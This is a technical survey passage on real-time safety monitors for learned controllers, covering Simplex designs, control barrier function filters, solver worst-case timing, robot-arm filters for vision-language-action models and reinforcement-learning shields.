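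The quadcopter has no separate backup controller. A planner sets a series of waypoints, and the network flies the quadcopter towards whatever target it receives. In each cycle, RusTReach checks several possible targets on the line between two waypoints, starting with the one nearest the next waypoint. It chooses the first whose boxes avoid all obstacles. If none do, the quadcopter needs outside help.

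The targets share the time budget equally. With five targets and a 25 ms budget, for example, each would get 5 ms. The boxes for each target are then coarser than if the monitor checked only one, so the monitor may reject a safe target and choose a slower route.

In a neighbourhood that was not in the network's training data, the quadcopter reached its destination at least 1.7 times faster than with a leading alternative method, and RusTReach stayed within its time limits. Navigation failures increased when the team went back to assuming a fixed command.

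RusTReach saves time by using only the command that the network gives for the state at the centre of each box, but this weakens its guarantee. Calculating every command that the network might give for the states in a box would take too long. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and the network swerves left from any position left of centre and right from any position right of it. At the exact centre, it might fly straight on. The boxes would then follow a path that the real quadcopter never takes, and the monitor could fail to detect a wall to one side. The first box is also a single point, with no allowance for sensor error. Potteiger and colleagues found that the central command tracked the real motion reasonably well, but with this shortcut the monitor can miss a hazard even when it has checked the whole horizon.

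### Fixing the number of steps

An anytime algorithm has no fixed amount of work, since it checks the remaining time before starting each new pass. If it underestimates how long the next pass will take, the safety check finishes late. A hard real-time system needs a limit on running time that engineers can prove in advance.

In *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, Lübke and Schupp (2021) obtained a bound on worst-case execution time (WCET) by fixing the precision before the calculation starts. In their version of the algorithm, a single number determines both the precision and the maximum number of times the main loop can run. Static analysis can use this loop limit to calculate the WCET bound. They suggest that a monitor could choose the precision in each cycle based on the time left before its deadline.

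Choosing the precision first can also save time. In the wall example, a monitor with 10 ms available could go straight to eight steps, finish in 8 ms, and accept the turn. The anytime algorithm would use its first 7 ms on three coarser passes and then run out of time. However, a fixed precision has to fit the time budget even if every step takes its longest possible time. When the steps run faster, the monitor finishes early, whereas the anytime algorithm would have used the remaining time to compute a more accurate answer.

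The smallest bound Lübke and Schupp report is 32.861 ms, on an Infineon XMC4500 processor. If the processor ran nothing else, it could run this check up to 30 times a second.

| Control period | Does the check fit? | Time left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | No | |
| 20 ms | No | |
| 50 ms | Yes | 17.1 ms |
| 100 ms | Yes | 67.1 ms |

A 50 ms period is tight if the processor also runs other tasks. With the two control tasks from the scheduling example, which together need 3 ms in every 10 ms, the check would finish after 47.9 ms. Higher precision would raise the bound and could easily make the check miss its deadline. The bound applies to one program on one processor, so a machine with more state variables would need its own analysis.

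### Keeping a verified plan in reserve

Another way to deal with a check whose running time is unpredictable is to keep the machine safe even if the check does not finish. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does this by checking whole sequences of commands, each of which must end in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still.

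In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds the commands that would follow it, for example braking to a stop. The monitor predicts the result of the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe and the check finishes in time, the monitor stores it in place of the previous one. Otherwise, it keeps the previous sequence. In both cases, the machine carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

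Suppose the delivery robot used this design. In one cycle, the monitor verifies and stores the sequence "follow the learned command for 50 ms, then brake to a stop", and the robot follows the learned command. If the next check runs out of time, the robot starts braking, which the monitor has already shown to be safe. If the following check succeeds, the learned controller takes over again after only 50 ms of braking.

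Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe however badly both controllers behave. The proof assumes that the first sequence is safe and that the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, so the monitor only replaces one safe sequence with another. The backup controller can even be a neural network, since the monitor checks everything it proposes. Most Simplex designs, including the one described by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, instead require engineers to verify the backup in advance.

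The monitor still needs a reliable timer and must always be able to read out the next stored command, but both tasks are short and easy to bound. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the controllers on separate hardware, so that a controller crash cannot stop the monitor. If checks are late too often, the machine stays safe but makes little progress.

The team first tested the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and the robots never came closer than 1.724 units. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, the team enclosed the reachable states with zonotopes. This took about 1.5 ms on a laptop, or 2 ms if the robots' motion was also uncertain. Both times are below 1% of the 300 ms control period, but they are measurements, not bounds. The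 robots' equations of motion were linear, which makes computing with zonotopes particularly fast.

A harder test involved simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller consisted of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft, and with three aircraft they let two pass within 175 feet of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. Black-Box Simplex can also let aircraft fly closer to their intended routes than the networks alone do. With four aircraft, the networks kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex allowed them within 1,600 feet of each other.

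The accepted manoeuvres were safe in simulation, but the check may be too slow for real aircraft. The monitor has two seconds to check each sequence, and the team's program simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. In two seconds, it can simulate about 110 s of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 s each for 15 aircraft simulated one after another. Crossing the 90,000-foot circle takes about 111 s. A monitor for 15 aircraft would probably need faster software or a separate processor for each aircraft. Otherwise, most checks could run out of time and leave the aircraft following their stored sequence, which at the start is to fly in circles.

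## Correcting commands by solving an optimisation problem each cycle

Black-Box Simplex either follows a proposed command or replaces it entirely. A safety filter instead solves an optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the proposed one, and even the slowest solve must finish within the latency budget.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Most of these filters use a control barrier function h(x), the kind of function with which Mehmood and colleagues decided when to switch controllers. It measures the safety margin left in state x, and the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. A filter uses it to limit the command and requires

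dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. Even at the fastest rate the condition allows, it decays exponentially towards zero and never reaches it.

For many machines, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so the condition takes the form aᵀu ≥ b. Here u lists the commands to the actuators, and the filter calculates a and b from the current state. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write the filter's task as finding the u that minimises

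½(u − u₀)ᵀW(u − u₀)

subject to aᵀu ≥ b and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max. The proposed command is u₀, and the weights in W make it more costly to change some actuators than others. A problem with a squared cost and linear constraints is called a quadratic program.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.5. The command is the speed u, so h shrinks at the rate u and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. The table shows the results for α = 2 per second when the learned controller always outputs 1.5 m/s.

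| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed the filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | 1.50 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.25 m | 0.75 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 5, the robot can keep its full speed until it is 0.8 m from the wall, but it then has to brake harder. When the robot follows the limit u = αh, its speed falls at the rate αu, which starts at 3 m/s² for α = 2 and 7.5 m/s² for α = 5. The designer therefore has to choose an α for which the brakes can produce the required deceleration.

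### When no command satisfies the constraints

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter's program may be infeasible, meaning it has no solution, when safety and actuator limits conflict. Suppose the robot in the example uses α = 2, can brake at 3 m/s² and has a control period of 50 ms, so its speed can fall by at most 0.15 m/s per period. It is driving at 1.5 m/s when a person steps out and h drops to 0.5 m. The filter must limit the speed to 1.0 m/s, but the brakes can only reduce it to 1.35 m/s by the next cycle.

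The robot can still stop in time, because braking from 1.5 m/s takes 0.375 m and it has 0.5 m. An infeasible program means only that no available command meets this condition. The machine may still be in the recoverable set, and a backup controller that simply brakes may succeed.

With a single safety constraint, aᵀu ≥ b, the filter can detect that no command satisfies it before starting to search. Autenrieb and colleagues set each actuator to whichever of its limits makes aᵀu larger. If aᵀu is still below b, no allowed command can satisfy the constraint. This test takes one multiplication and one addition per actuator.

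### Why solving times vary

The wall example needs only a comparison between two speeds. With several actuators and constraints, the solver must find which constraints the best command will satisfy with no margin. An active-set solver guesses this set of constraints, solves the resulting equations and revises the guess if the answer is wrong. The number of revisions depends on the machine's state. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with problem size in the worst case, although active-set solvers are often fast on small and medium-sized problems.

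Interior-point solvers instead approach the answer in a series of steps and stop when the remaining error is small enough. Common versions usually need fewer than 50 steps but may fail to converge on some problems. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) reports simulations in which a standard solver took 0.658 ms on average and 20.1 ms in the slowest case, about 30 times as long.

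Nearly all solvers let engineers cap the number of steps. A cap limits the running time, but it can leave the filter with an unsafe command. Suppose a solver starts from the proposed speed of 1.5 m/s and halves its distance from the safe limit of 1.0 m/s at every step. If it is capped at three steps, it returns 1.06 m/s, which is still too fast. Wu and colleagues describe relying on a cap as "cheating", because the returned commands vary in accuracy. A filter with a cap should at least test the returned command against the constraints, which takes far less work than finding it, and have another command ready in case the test fails.

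Wu and colleagues designed a solver, EIQP, whose number of steps engineers can calculate in advance. For a convex quadratic program, it always takes exactly

N = ⌈log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))⌉

steps, where n is the number of variables plus constraints in the solver's standard form and ε is the permitted error. With n = 10 and ε = one millionth, N is 122. With n = 100, it is 438. Both are well above the 50 or so steps that common interior-point solvers usually need, so this predictability costs speed in a typical cycle. The solver also reports infeasible programs within the same number of steps. It identified every infeasible program in a set of random tests, while two widely used solvers missed some.

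The team tested EIQP on a controller that plans several control periods ahead for an aircraft model. Predictive safety filters also plan ahead and have to solve similar optimisation problems. The control period was 50 ms, and the solver ran on an Apple M4 desktop computer.

| Prediction horizon | Solving time | Fits within 50 ms? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 1.6 ms | Yes |
| 10 periods | 8.7 ms | Yes |
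| 15 periods | 22.8 ms | Yes |
| 20 periods | 47.6 ms | Yes |
| 25 periods | 86.3 ms | No |

The team recommends a horizon of ten periods. With horizons of 15 periods or more, the aircraft slightly broke its constraints, because the larger programs needed a smaller ε and therefore more steps.

Wu and colleagues expect that programs of the same size will almost always take the same time to solve on a given processor. The number of arithmetic operations is fixed for a given size, but a WCET bound must also cover cache misses and interference from other cores.

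### Faster methods for simpler programs

If the filter has only one safety constraint, it can find the exact answer in very few steps. Suppose a vehicle needs at least 6 kN of braking force, the learned controller has requested none, and the vehicle has two brakes with limits of 2 kN and 10 kN. If the filter penalises changes to both brakes equally, it first assigns 3 kN to each. This exceeds the first brake's limit, so the filter fixes that brake at 2 kN and assigns the remaining 4 kN to the second.

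Autenrieb and colleagues prove that an actuator fixed at its limit in this way never has to be released, so the method needs at most n passes for n actuators. If the proposed command is outside the actuators' limits, a related method goes through at most 2n points where an actuator reaches or leaves a limit.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested both methods on random problems in MATLAB. With 32 actuators, the more general method took a median of 0.054 ms, about a tenth of the time that two standard solvers took. It solved all 1,920 feasible problems, while a standard interior-point solver failed on seven, all of them problems in which the actuators could barely satisfy the constraint. A real machine meets such problems when it has almost no safe commands left, so a solver can be least reliable when a failure is most dangerous. Autenrieb and colleagues stress that their bound on the number of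 steps is not a WCET.

When there are several constraints, Goel's method corrects the proposed command only for those it violates. A formula gives the smallest correction that makes the command just satisfy them. This correction may break a constraint that the original command satisfied, or it may be larger than necessary. The filter therefore accepts the corrected command only after checking that it is the exact solution to the full optimisation problem.

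If the check fails, the filter can try every group of constraints that might determine the answer. With ten constraints, there are 56 groups for two commands and 848 for six. Engineers can budget for that number in advance, but they have to allow time for the full search even if the formula nearly always works. In Goel's tests, the method took 0.017 ms on average and 3.81 ms at most. It was much faster than the standard solver, but its slowest run took over 200 times as long as its average run.

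The method in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) has a similar problem. It divides the machine's states into regions, uses a formula for the best command within each, and calls a solver only when the machine enters a new region. This lowers the average load, but any cycle in which the machine enters a new region must still leave time for the solver.

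For some small systems, engineers can work out all the formulas offline. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) does this for an electric motor drive with a control period of 150 µs, and reports a worst-case execution time of 28.04 µs, or 19% of the period. For more complex systems, the paper proposes a learned approximation, but its formal guarantees apply only to the exact program.

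### Why non-convex problems are hard to bound

These methods all rely on the optimisation problem being convex. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permitted commands is also permitted, and a permitted command that is better than all nearby ones is the best overall. A solver can therefore improve its answer step by step without getting stuck at a poor one.

An obstacle straight ahead can make the problem non-convex. Steering left or right may be safe, but averaging the two commands would steer the robot into the obstacle. A solver that considers only left turns may miss a smaller correction to the right. If the robot has to pass ten obstacles, each on the left or the right, there are 1,024 combinations. A solver may rule out most of them quickly in one cycle and have to examine many in the next, so its usual running time is a poor predictor of its worst-case running time.

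Predicting several steps ahead can create the same difficulty. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, note that such a prediction generally depends on the command in a nonlinear way. For machines with linear equations of motion, they keep the constraints linear by assuming that the command stays constant over the whole prediction horizon.

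Engineers can also choose one side of the obstacle in advance and consider only commands that pass on that side. This makes the problem convex, but the filter may reject a safe route on the other side. Another option is to replace a curved constraint with a straight-line approximation around the current state. The problem is then easy to solve, but the filter may accept an unsafe command unless engineers add a margin for the approximation error.

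### What happens between two commands

The barrier condition assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but the motors hold each command for a whole period. A command may satisfy the condition when the period begins and violate it before it ends.

Suppose the robot approaching the wall has a control period of 100 ms, and its designer chooses α = 15 so that the filter intervenes late. When h is 10 cm, the filter permits 1.5 m/s. At that speed the robot covers 15 cm before the next command, so it ends up 5 cm past the limit, even though every calculation was correct and finished on time.

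A margin can prevent this. Let c = dh/dt + αh, which the original condition keeps at or above zero. If the state changes at a rate of at most Δ, it can change by at most ΔT during a period of length T. If each unit of change in the state lowers c by at most l, then c can fall by at most lΔT before the next command. The filter should therefore require

c ≥ lΔT

at the start of the period, so that c stays at or above zero until the end.

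For the robot, c = αh − u. The speed u stays fixed during the period, and h changes by at most 1.5T, so the new rule is

u ≤ α(h − 1.5T)

This is the original rule with the wall moved closer by the distance the robot can cover in one period at top speed. The extra clearance grows from 1.5 cm for a 10 ms period to 15 cm for 100 ms. With the 100 ms period, the robot must stop before h falls below 15 cm, so it loses some usable space.

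*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) derives a more general margin,

(l₁Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1)

where l₁ plays the role of l, and l₂ describes how strongly the machine's motion depends on its state. For short periods, this is close to the simple margin. If l₂ is 2 per second, it is 11% larger for a 100 ms period but more than three times as large for a one-second period. This margin uses the worst values from the whole safe set. A margin calculated for the current state can be smaller, but the filter then has to calculate it in every cycle.

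*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) instead uses reachable sets to calculate the margin for periods from 10 to 100 ms, and also finds that it grows with the period. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) builds the held command into the barrier condition. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) accepts small violations, which stay within a known limit if the filter updates often enough. This may suit a comfort margin around an obstacle better than a boundary that must never be crossed, such as the edge of a cliff.

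Wabersich and colleagues avoid the continuous-time condition by predicting the margin at the next sample and requiring it to be at least (1 − s) times the current margin, where s is between 0 and 1. For the robot, this gives u ≤ sh/T. With h = 10 cm and T = 100 ms, setting s to 1 permits 1.0 m/s, which brings the robot exactly to the limit, while setting it to 0.5 permits 0.5 m/s. This rule leaves less unused space than the simple margin because it uses the actual command instead of the top speed. However, it tests only the end of each period, so it can miss a violation between two samples.

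### Allowing for actuator delay

A command may also take effect long after the filter sends it. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) handles a known delay by predicting the machine's state when the new command will take effect. The filter stores the commands it has already sent, simulates their effect on the machine, and applies the barrier condition to the predicted state.

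Suppose the robot's motors respond after 0.2 s, and the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s with h = 0.75 m and α = 2. Without a prediction, the filter would permit 1.5 m/s. But the robot will travel 0.3 m before the new command takes effect, which reduces h to 0.45 m and the correct limit to 0.9 m/s.

With a 50 ms control period, four commands are always on their way to the motors. Kiss and colleagues write that the filter has "no authority" over them. If those commands will take the robot past its limit, no new command can prevent it. Their safety proof therefore assumes that the robot stays safe until the first filtered command takes effect.

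The filter's own running time is part of the delay. Engineers can keep that part constant by always sending the command at the end of the period, even when the solver finishes early. This lengthens the delay in most cycles, but the prediction then covers a fixed number of steps, which makes its running time easier to bound.

Kiss and colleagues simulated a car with a delay of 1.2 s, starting at 20 m/s and 105 m behind a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. The car kept to its safe-distance rule and its acceleration limit when the prediction was accurate, but broke both without the prediction. When the filter used a delay of only 0.6 s, the car again broke the safe-distance rule. Adding a margin that grows as the car approaches the edge of the safe set corrected this. The distance and acceleration rules can conflict during braking, so designers have to check that the optimisation problem still has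 a solution after they add the margin.

If engineers don't know the exact delay, they can use a prediction horizon that is certain to exceed it. Paredes Salazar and colleagues simulated a simple moving object with a one-step delay that their filter did not model. The object stayed within its limits when the filter's horizon was longer than the delay.

### Two filters for robot arms

Two studies from 2026 fitted filters to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The model can complete a task while knocking over unrelated objects. Both filters enclose the hazards and parts of the arm in ellipsoids and use a quadratic program to keep the arm away from the hazards. Each has a target of one command every 50 ms.

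*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses internal signals from the model to identify which object the model is reaching for. The filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at every step. The table gives average times over 200 steps on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors.

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Find objects in the camera image | 19.3 ms |
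| Calculate their positions from depth data | 9.1 ms |
| Identify the target | 9.4 ms |
| Solve the quadratic program | 11.4 ms |
| Whole filter | 49.3 ms |

The quadratic program takes less than a quarter of the total time. On average, the filter leaves only 0.7 ms of the 50 ms period unused, so even small variations could make some cycles late. The program has one constraint per obstacle, so a timing bound would require a limit on the number of obstacles.

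Each call to the π0.5 model takes 243 ms and produces eight actions, or about 30 ms per action. Together, the model and the filter take almost 80 ms per step, so they have to run in parallel to keep up.

The frequent updates helped when obstacles moved. Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the arm collided in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that never updated the obstacle's position, and 27% with the full filter. When the obstacles stood still, the full filter did slightly worse than the one without updates, which had received the exact starting position. Both filters protect only the arm's hand, so the elbow can still hit something.

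*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. On a laptop processor, the filter solved its optimisation problem in 2.0 ms at the median and 2.2 ms at the 99th percentile, but these measurements don't guarantee a worst-case time.

In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. The share in which the arm completed its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. In the study, a collision means that the hazard moved by more than 1 mm, even if the arm did not touch it directly. The collision rate for direct contact alone fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

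The team also tested a physical arm on four tasks while a person carried an obstacle across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. The number of runs is small, and the obstacle's path varied because a person carried it.

### Why a fast solver does not make a fast monitor

Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter updates the hazard's position every five steps, or every 250 ms. In the simulations, a moving hazard travelled at 50 mm/s, so it could move 12.5 mm between updates but only about 0.1 mm during the 2.2 ms the solver needs. A faster solver would therefore barely reduce the error in the hazard position the filter uses.

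More frequent updates did not help much either. In one test condition, the collision rate stayed between 22.76% and 24.84% for update intervals from one step to 20. The tracker's position was already wrong by 48 to 50 mm at each of these intervals, which is about as far as a hazard moving at 50 mm/s travels in 20 steps, or one second. The collision rate rose to 28.37% with an interval of 40 steps and 29.97% with 80, almost the same as with no updates. A hazard moving four times as fast would cover 50 mm in five steps, so the collision rate would probably start to rise at much shorter intervals.

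The learned model causes a longer delay, because the control loop stops for 177.3 ms while the model produces each batch of ten actions. The stop lasts more than three 50 ms periods, during which the hazard can move another 9 mm. This delay is not visible in the average computing time, which is only 20.3 ms per period for the model, tracker and filter together.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that corrections can also make the learned model perform worse, because they can push the robot into situations that its training data did not cover. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to about 22%. Huang and colleagues trained their models on demonstrations that completed each task along several paths. In tests on a real arm, up to 90% of these models'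 runs succeeded without a collision, compared with none for models with ordinary training.

The five constraints in Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter can conflict, for example if the gripper has to move one way to avoid the hazard and the forearm has to move the other way. If the optimisation problem has no solution, the filter records the failure and executes the learned model's original command. This leaves the arm unprotected just when the solver has found no command that meets the safety conditions. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop instead.

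## Shields for reinforcement learning and delayed observations

A safety filter has to solve its optimisation problem while the machine is moving. Most shields move that work to the design stage, when a program analyses every state in a finite model and stores the safe actions for each one. During operation, the shield only has to look up the current state.

### Finding safe actions by solving a game

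*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield by treating safety as a game between the agent, which is the learned controller, and its environment. The two take turns, and the agent loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. A winning strategy for the agent therefore keeps the machine safe against any move the model allows the environment to make.

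Suppose a robot moves along a row of floor cells towards a ledge, at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step, the agent raises the speed by 1, holds it or lowers it by 1, and the robot then moves at the new speed. The environment's only move is to make the floor slippery or not. On a slippery floor, a moving robot slides one cell further. A state consists of the robot's speed and its distance to the ledge, and the robot falls if the distance reaches zero.

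The program first marks states with a distance of zero as unsafe. It then repeatedly removes states in which every available action could lead to an unsafe or removed state, until none are left to remove.

| Speed | Distances removed in round 1 | Distances removed in round 2 | Distances that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | none | none | 1 or more |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | none | 3 or more |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 6 or more |

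A robot moving at speed 3, five cells from the ledge, cannot fall in the next step if it brakes. But braking may leave it two cells away at speed 2, a state that round 1 removed, so round 2 removes the robot's current state too. Round 3 removes nothing, so the remaining states form the winning region, which corresponds to the recoverable set.

For each remaining state, the shield stores every action that is certain to keep the robot in the winning region. At speed 1 and six cells from the ledge, all three actions qualify. At five cells, speeding up could leave the robot two cells away at speed 2, so the shield stores only holding and braking.

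The same method can handle rules about time. Alshiekh and colleagues apply it to a 100-litre water tank with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then force a violation. The proof depends on the model, and the stored table is wrong if the real floor can make the robot slide two cells.

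### Before or after the agent

A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses and needs only the state, so a computer can look up the safe actions while the neural network is still running. A post-shield replaces an unsafe choice afterwards, so its lookup always adds to the delay.

A post-shield works with any controller, including one that has finished training, whereas a pre-shield needs an agent that can accept a restricted list of actions. However, a post-shield needs a rule for choosing the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest the least risky action, the safe action that the agent rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking. If no action is safe enough, their pre-shield permits only the least risky ones.

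Adding a shield after training can reduce performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a pre-shield learn a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits. An agent trained without one may learn a strategy that conflicts with a shield added later, so each correction reduces performance more.

### How large the table gets

With ten possible distances, the ledge robot has 40 states. Realistic models are much larger. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) models two cars approaching a junction, each with 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds, which gives about 1.15 million states. With one bit per state for each of three actions, the table takes about 0.4 MB. A third car would multiply the number of states by 1,071, to more than 1.2 billion.

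The time needed to calculate the table also grows. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average times for Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses ice with holes in it. The calculation took 0.15 s for a grid of 5 by 5 cells and 15.4 s for one of 50 by 50, an increase of about a hundredfold, roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

If the table is a simple array in memory, every lookup runs the same few instructions. A large table will not fit in the cache, but a timing analysis can allow for a fixed number of cache misses. Other forms of storage can be slower. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) warns of significant delays when a shield has to search a huge database.

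Neighbouring states often have the same safe actions, so engineers can compress the table. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) merges such states into larger boxes and stores them as a decision tree, a branching set of questions such as "is the speed below 2?". In the tests of *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), converting tables to trees made them 10 to 100 times smaller. A tree's worst-case execution time depends on its longest chain of questions.

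Another way to limit the table's size is to build several small shields. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a shield for a self-parking car that uses a separate copy for each nearby pedestrian and permits only the actions that every copy allows. The number of lookups grows with the number of pedestrians, but the table stays the same size. The copies can conflict, for example if the car must accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another. This never happened in the tests, because hard braking is usually safe at parking speeds, but the combined shield has no guarantee. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also splits the model into parts and calculates their shields in parallel.

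*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces computation during operation by checking the neural network in advance and activating the shield only in regions where the network might act unsafely. The latency budget must still cover the cycles in which the shield runs.

According to Pranger and Könighofer, researchers have rarely used shields in reinforcement learning because the software was hard to connect to standard training programs and the required models take expertise to write. Their library, TempestPy, solves the connection problem, but it generates models automatically only for a set of simple grid environments. Users working in other environments still have to write their own.

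### Calculating a shield between decisions

An online shield avoids the large table by analysing only the states that the agent may soon reach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes one for agents that do not have to decide at every step. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has no choice to make until it reaches the next junction. While it drives there, the shield calculates how likely each turning is to lead to a collision within a fixed number of steps. It has to allow for every move that other robots might make before the robot arrives. The shield then blocks the turnings that are too risky.

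The team tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake can turn only at crossings and races the other to eat all the apples of its own colour. The table shows how long the shield took on a laptop-class processor, based on 200 calculations.

| Horizon | Average time | Maximum observed time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 20 steps | under 1 s | about 3 s |
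| Nearly 30 steps | over 10 s | minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the horizon because a longer horizon includes more crossings, and each crossing multiplies the possible futures. The length of the snakes made little difference. Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to precompute a shield with a horizon of only ten steps for a similar game.

Könighofer and colleagues give no bound on how long an online shield's calculation takes. They recommend online shields where the average time between decisions is longer than the average calculation time. Some results may still be late, so they also require a safe alternative, such as waiting. Waiting is usually possible for a robot in an empty corridor but may not be for a car approaching a junction at speed.

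With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while an agent trained and tested without it won 54. The shielded agent never lost a game through a collision during training.

The benefit was smaller for a more capable agent that used a neural network. The team trained four versions of it and tested each in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. Two versions received a penalty during training for every action the shield blocked.

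| Shield during training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Strict, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents performed about equally well with the shield. Without it, the agents trained with a shield did worse than the one trained without one, even those that had received penalties. Phan and colleagues' pendulum controllers also came to depend on their filter, but penalties solved the problem in that case.

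### Short horizons, coarse grids and risk limits

A shield with a finite horizon can let the agent enter a state from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding danger. In the ledge example, a shield with a one-step horizon would let the robot reach speed 3 four cells from the ledge. From there, braking prevents a fall in the next step, but the robot may still fall in the step after that. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points.

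A coarse grid makes a shield more conservative. If the ledge robot's sensor could not distinguish five cells from six, the shield would have to forbid speeding up at both distances, even though speeding up is safe at six. With a finer grid, the shield forbids fewer safe actions but takes more memory.

For machines with continuous motion, the way the program builds the grid can also make the shield unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues simulate the machine's motion from a limited number of points in each cell to find which cells it can reach from there. If every simulation misses a rare path to an unsafe cell, the shield may permit an action that leads there. More simulations make this less likely, and engineers can test the finished shield statistically. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* found that as few as three points per variable could produce a shield that passed such tests,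 but passing them does not prove that the shield is safe.

Many shields permit some risk because a rule that forbids every possible accident could block almost every action. A common rule permits an action if the probability of an accident is below a threshold, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. But the agent may take another risk at the next step. If it takes 20 separate risks of 5%, the probability of at least one accident is 64%.

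Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can both keep the total risk below a chosen limit and leave every sufficiently safe agent alone. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room contains a shortcut that always causes an accident, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the shortcut in only one room, whichever it is, has an accident half the time and so meets the limit, while an agent that takes it in both rooms always has an accident. When the robot is in one room, the shield cannot know what the agent would have done in the other, so it must either block some agents that meet the limit or permit one that does not.

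Heck and colleagues also construct shields that do guarantee the limit and gradually permit more actions as they process records of the agent's behaviour. These shields may need many records, and their decisions can depend on the whole history of a run, not just the current state.

### Acting on an old observation

A table of safe actions is reliable only if the shield has the current state. Sensor data arrive late, and other vehicles or people may have moved in the meantime. The filters for delayed actuators predict the single state in which a command will take effect, but a shield for a game has to account for every state the environment could have produced.

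The delay-resilient shields of Cano Córdoba and colleagues store the actions sent since the last available observation. From that observation and those actions, they determine every state the machine might be in now, and they permit only actions that are safe in all of those states.

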